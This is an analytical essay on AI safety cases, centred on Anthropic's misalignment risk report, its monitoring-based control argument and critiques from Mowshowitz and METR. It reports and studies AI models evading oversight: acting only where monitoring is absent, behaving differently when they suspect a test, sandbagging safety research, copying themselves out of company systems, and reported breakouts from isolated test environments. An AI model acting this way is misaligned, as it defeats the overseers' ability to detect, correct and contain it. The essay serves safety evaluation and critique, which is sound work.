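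The first limitation Anthropic lists for its misalignment assessment is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. It adds that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be both harder to find and more harmful than expected. Sudden changes with scale could make good test results outdated, while the other three problems could make them misleading. These problems are also likely to occur together, since a more capable model would probably be better at recognising tests and at reasoning silently.

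### Catching harm that can be undone

Claim 5 contains Anthropic's most developed control argument. For harm that is reversible and starts inside the company, it has four links:

1. A misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, not just one.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors.
3. The company would probably detect at least one of them.
4. Having detected one, it would probably mitigate the harm.

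If attempts are independent, m is the share that happens under monitoring, d is the chance that a monitored attempt is detected, and n is the number of attempts, then

P(at least one detected) = 1 − (1 − md)ⁿ

If the developer monitors 90% of attempts and detects only 50% of those it monitors, it would still detect at least one of ten attempts about 99.7% of the time. The argument is attractive because a mediocre monitor is sufficient. If detection leads to successful mitigation 90% of the time, both steps succeed in about 90% of cases, and improving the monitor further would add almost nothing.

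The first link distinguishes this argument from the control arguments that Clymer and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues describe. Those researchers assume a system that pursues its best strategy. Anthropic assumes one that has to try repeatedly, which is a claim about how the model behaves or how unreliable it is. In this example, a model that could do the damage in one attempt would face a 45% chance of detection. A model that could tell where monitoring was absent would make all its attempts there and have no chance of being detected. Claim 1 is supposed to rule out that second model, so the control argument's assumption of independence depends on the inability argument.

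Mowshowitz has a different worry about the third link. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, such as models taking improper shortcuts to finish a task, and he doubts that dangerous misbehaviour would look distinct enough for anyone to react. An alarm that staff have learned to treat as routine does not provide the kind of detection the chain requires.

Whether harm can be reversed matters because much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it reviews transcripts after the event. That is good enough for a backdoor in code if someone finds it before anyone relies on it, but not for stolen weights. For irreversible harm, the company also has measures that can block an action, including security around the weights, isolation and review of code changes. Anthropic argues that the likely routes to irreversible harm are a model copying itself out of the company's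 systems or running persistently without permission, and that it would probably catch and contain either before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company can reliably prevent a model from copying itself out, and finds the argument that it could contain one afterwards even weaker.

Two other parts of Claim 5 have less support. On general sandbagging in safety research, Anthropic argues that the effect is unlikely to be catastrophic and that the company might catch it, though it accepts that such behaviour is inherently hard to detect. Mowshowitz agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered eventually. He thinks a model that merely lacks motivation for the work would be harder to catch, and that this already happens to some extent. On use by outside customers, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to begin there because the volume is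 lower and the uses are more conservative than inside the company.

Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that its list of eight routes is sufficient, mainly because it tried to think of every route and could answer each one on the list. Mowshowitz compares this to machine learning, where a model's score counts only on examples it did not see in training. Showing that defences handle the eight threats they were designed for tells a developer little about how they would handle others.

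### From "very low" to "low"

Together, the claims about covered misalignment imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it as low rather than very low. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explained that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Those incidents were far from catastrophic, and Anthropic did not conclude that its models had been plotting. They mattered because Anthropic discovered them only when it searched its old test runs, after OpenAI announced on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had broken out of an isolated environment. Until then, Anthropic had counted the absence of known incidents as evidence, even for months in which models had reached real systems without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz asks whether the company is sure that it would notice. The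 Hugging Face incident also made Anthropic less confident in one of the supports for Claim 3, that severe misalignment would be obvious if it occurred.

The rating therefore rose because the evidence was weaker, not because the models were found to have become worse. This is how a safety case should work. If a developer is confident because its checks found no problems, and then learns that one of those checks wasn't working, its confidence should fall even if nothing went wrong. It is unclear whether raising the rating by one step was enough. The company gives its risk levels in words, so outsiders can't tell how much uncertainty separates "very low" from "low", or compare either with a limit such as 0.1%.

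Mowshowitz also noticed that the higher rating followed from the report's structure. Claim 8 rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk cannot be smaller than this one part of it. The overall rating therefore could not have been "very low", even if every other risk were zero.

The report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. One concern it raises is that training might have fitted the models to the alignment tests, which would make good scores less informative. An objection like this is useful whatever the reviewer's motives, because people can check it. Claude's approval would be much less useful, because the assessment is supposed to establish whether models of this family can be trusted.

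### What the outside reviewers relied on

METR published its review of the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

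For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected the terms to be different in future. For its November review of the automated-research section, METR also had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether it had. The harsher judgement on misalignment therefore comes from the reviewers who had seen less, and Anthropic may have information that addresses some of what they found inadequate.

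Even so, the disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about the rating. Anthropic's argument consists largely of trustworthiness and control claims, with one inability claim underneath them. METR set most of that aside and reached the same conclusion from inability. The two arguments have different lifespans. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, a 2% chance that it is capable enough, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop a capable attempt. The risk is

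0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises 25-fold to 1.25%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two factors from 2.5% to 0.1%. A reader who accepts METR's view doubts that current methods can measure either factor well enough to support a claim of such a reduction.

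Anthropic's version would not necessarily last longer. Its trustworthiness and control claims could in principle still hold after a large gain in general capability, but Claim 1 would have to hold too. Skills such as silent reasoning and careful planning help make a model useful, so the company would be relying on models becoming much better at most things while remaining poor at concealment. AISI's and OpenAI's findings about written reasoning suggest that this is not happening. A "low" rating that two parties support for different reasons can still be correct, but it gives less assurance about the next model than about the current one.

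### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, reported improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Among other examples, it said the models had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic kept its assessment of misalignment risk at low.

AISI found that a pre-release version usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks out of its test environment in 3% of scenarios overall, but never in the 80% where it suspects a test. It then breaks out in 15% of the scenarios it takes to be real (0.03 / 0.2). A developer who knew only the overall rate could not tell this model from one that breaks out in 3% of scenarios whether or not it suspects a test.

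Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but described such judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes". Evaluators gather data, the numbers go up moderately, and the company decides whether the new model has crossed the threshold. Verbal ratings can also hide a trend. If "low" covered 0.1% to 1%, the risk could grow almost tenfold from one model to the next without changing the label.

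### A view across four companies

In METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators asked whether the AI agents in use at the four companies between 16 February and 16 March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The study did not start from a developer's argument, but these three conditions correspond closely to the three arguments. An agent without the means fits an inability argument, one without the motive fits a trustworthiness argument, and one without the opportunity fits a control argument.

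The agents plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment, so none of the arguments could confidently rule one out. A narrower combination of inability and control still held against a large one. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary of the study, gives some of the supporting figures. Monitors caught more than 80% of attacks in artificial scenarios, and agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion where human experts scored about 90%. That gap is a fairly thin margin of safety for a skill that was improving.

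The study was narrower than Anthropic's August report. It was a pilot that covered one month and only agents inside the companies. It also left out ways in which AI might undermine human control indirectly, according to the same summary. Only two of Anthropic's eight routes, self-copying and unauthorised internal running, directly match the study's question, so it is not a verdict on sabotaged research or poisoned training data. However, it applied the same method to four companies. METR also stated that, except where noted, no company had withheld further information important to the conclusions.

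OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply while a model is still in training, whereas Anthropic's August report describes models that already existed a month before. During training, an inability argument has to rely on tests of intermediate versions and a forecast of what further training will add, so it needs a wider margin than it would at release. There are also no months of uneventful public use yet, like those that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. A control argument has to cover the training environment itself. The Hugging Face incident shows why that is worth doing, since it involved models in internal tests that no customer was using.

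The procedure in the guidelines can produce a strong safety case or a weak one. Anthropic has exposed more of its actual reasoning to criticism, and much of the criticism in this section was possible only because it did. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the reports, came to the same view and remarked that the company had disclosed a good deal it did not have to.

### Claims that outsiders can check

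Cotra complains that AI companies do not make claims that outsiders can cleanly check. Claim 1 is a good example, because critics can dispute what counts as "strong" covert capabilities and how low a probability "unlikely" implies, and no single published result would oblige Anthropic to withdraw the claim.

The company's assessment of biological weapons comes closer to what Cotra wants. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (its first threshold, CB-1), but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one (its second, CB-2). It therefore used safeguards against the first threat on the widely available version, Fable 5.1, and an inability argument for the second. Readers can see which argument applies to each threat and what kind of finding would require a different argument.

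The thresholds themselves are less firm. Anthropic revised its thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons in its August report. Mowshowitz reads the new weapons threshold as covering only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and not other ways it might help. He accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher standard for doing so when a new model is about to reach the threshold.

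It is also unclear what result would meet the threshold. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 against CB-2, expert teams used the model on a demanding exercise. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the threshold, but asked what higher number would have counted. If Anthropic had said before the test that a feasibility score of 5 would end the inability argument, outsiders could have checked the result against that score and seen how much margin was left.
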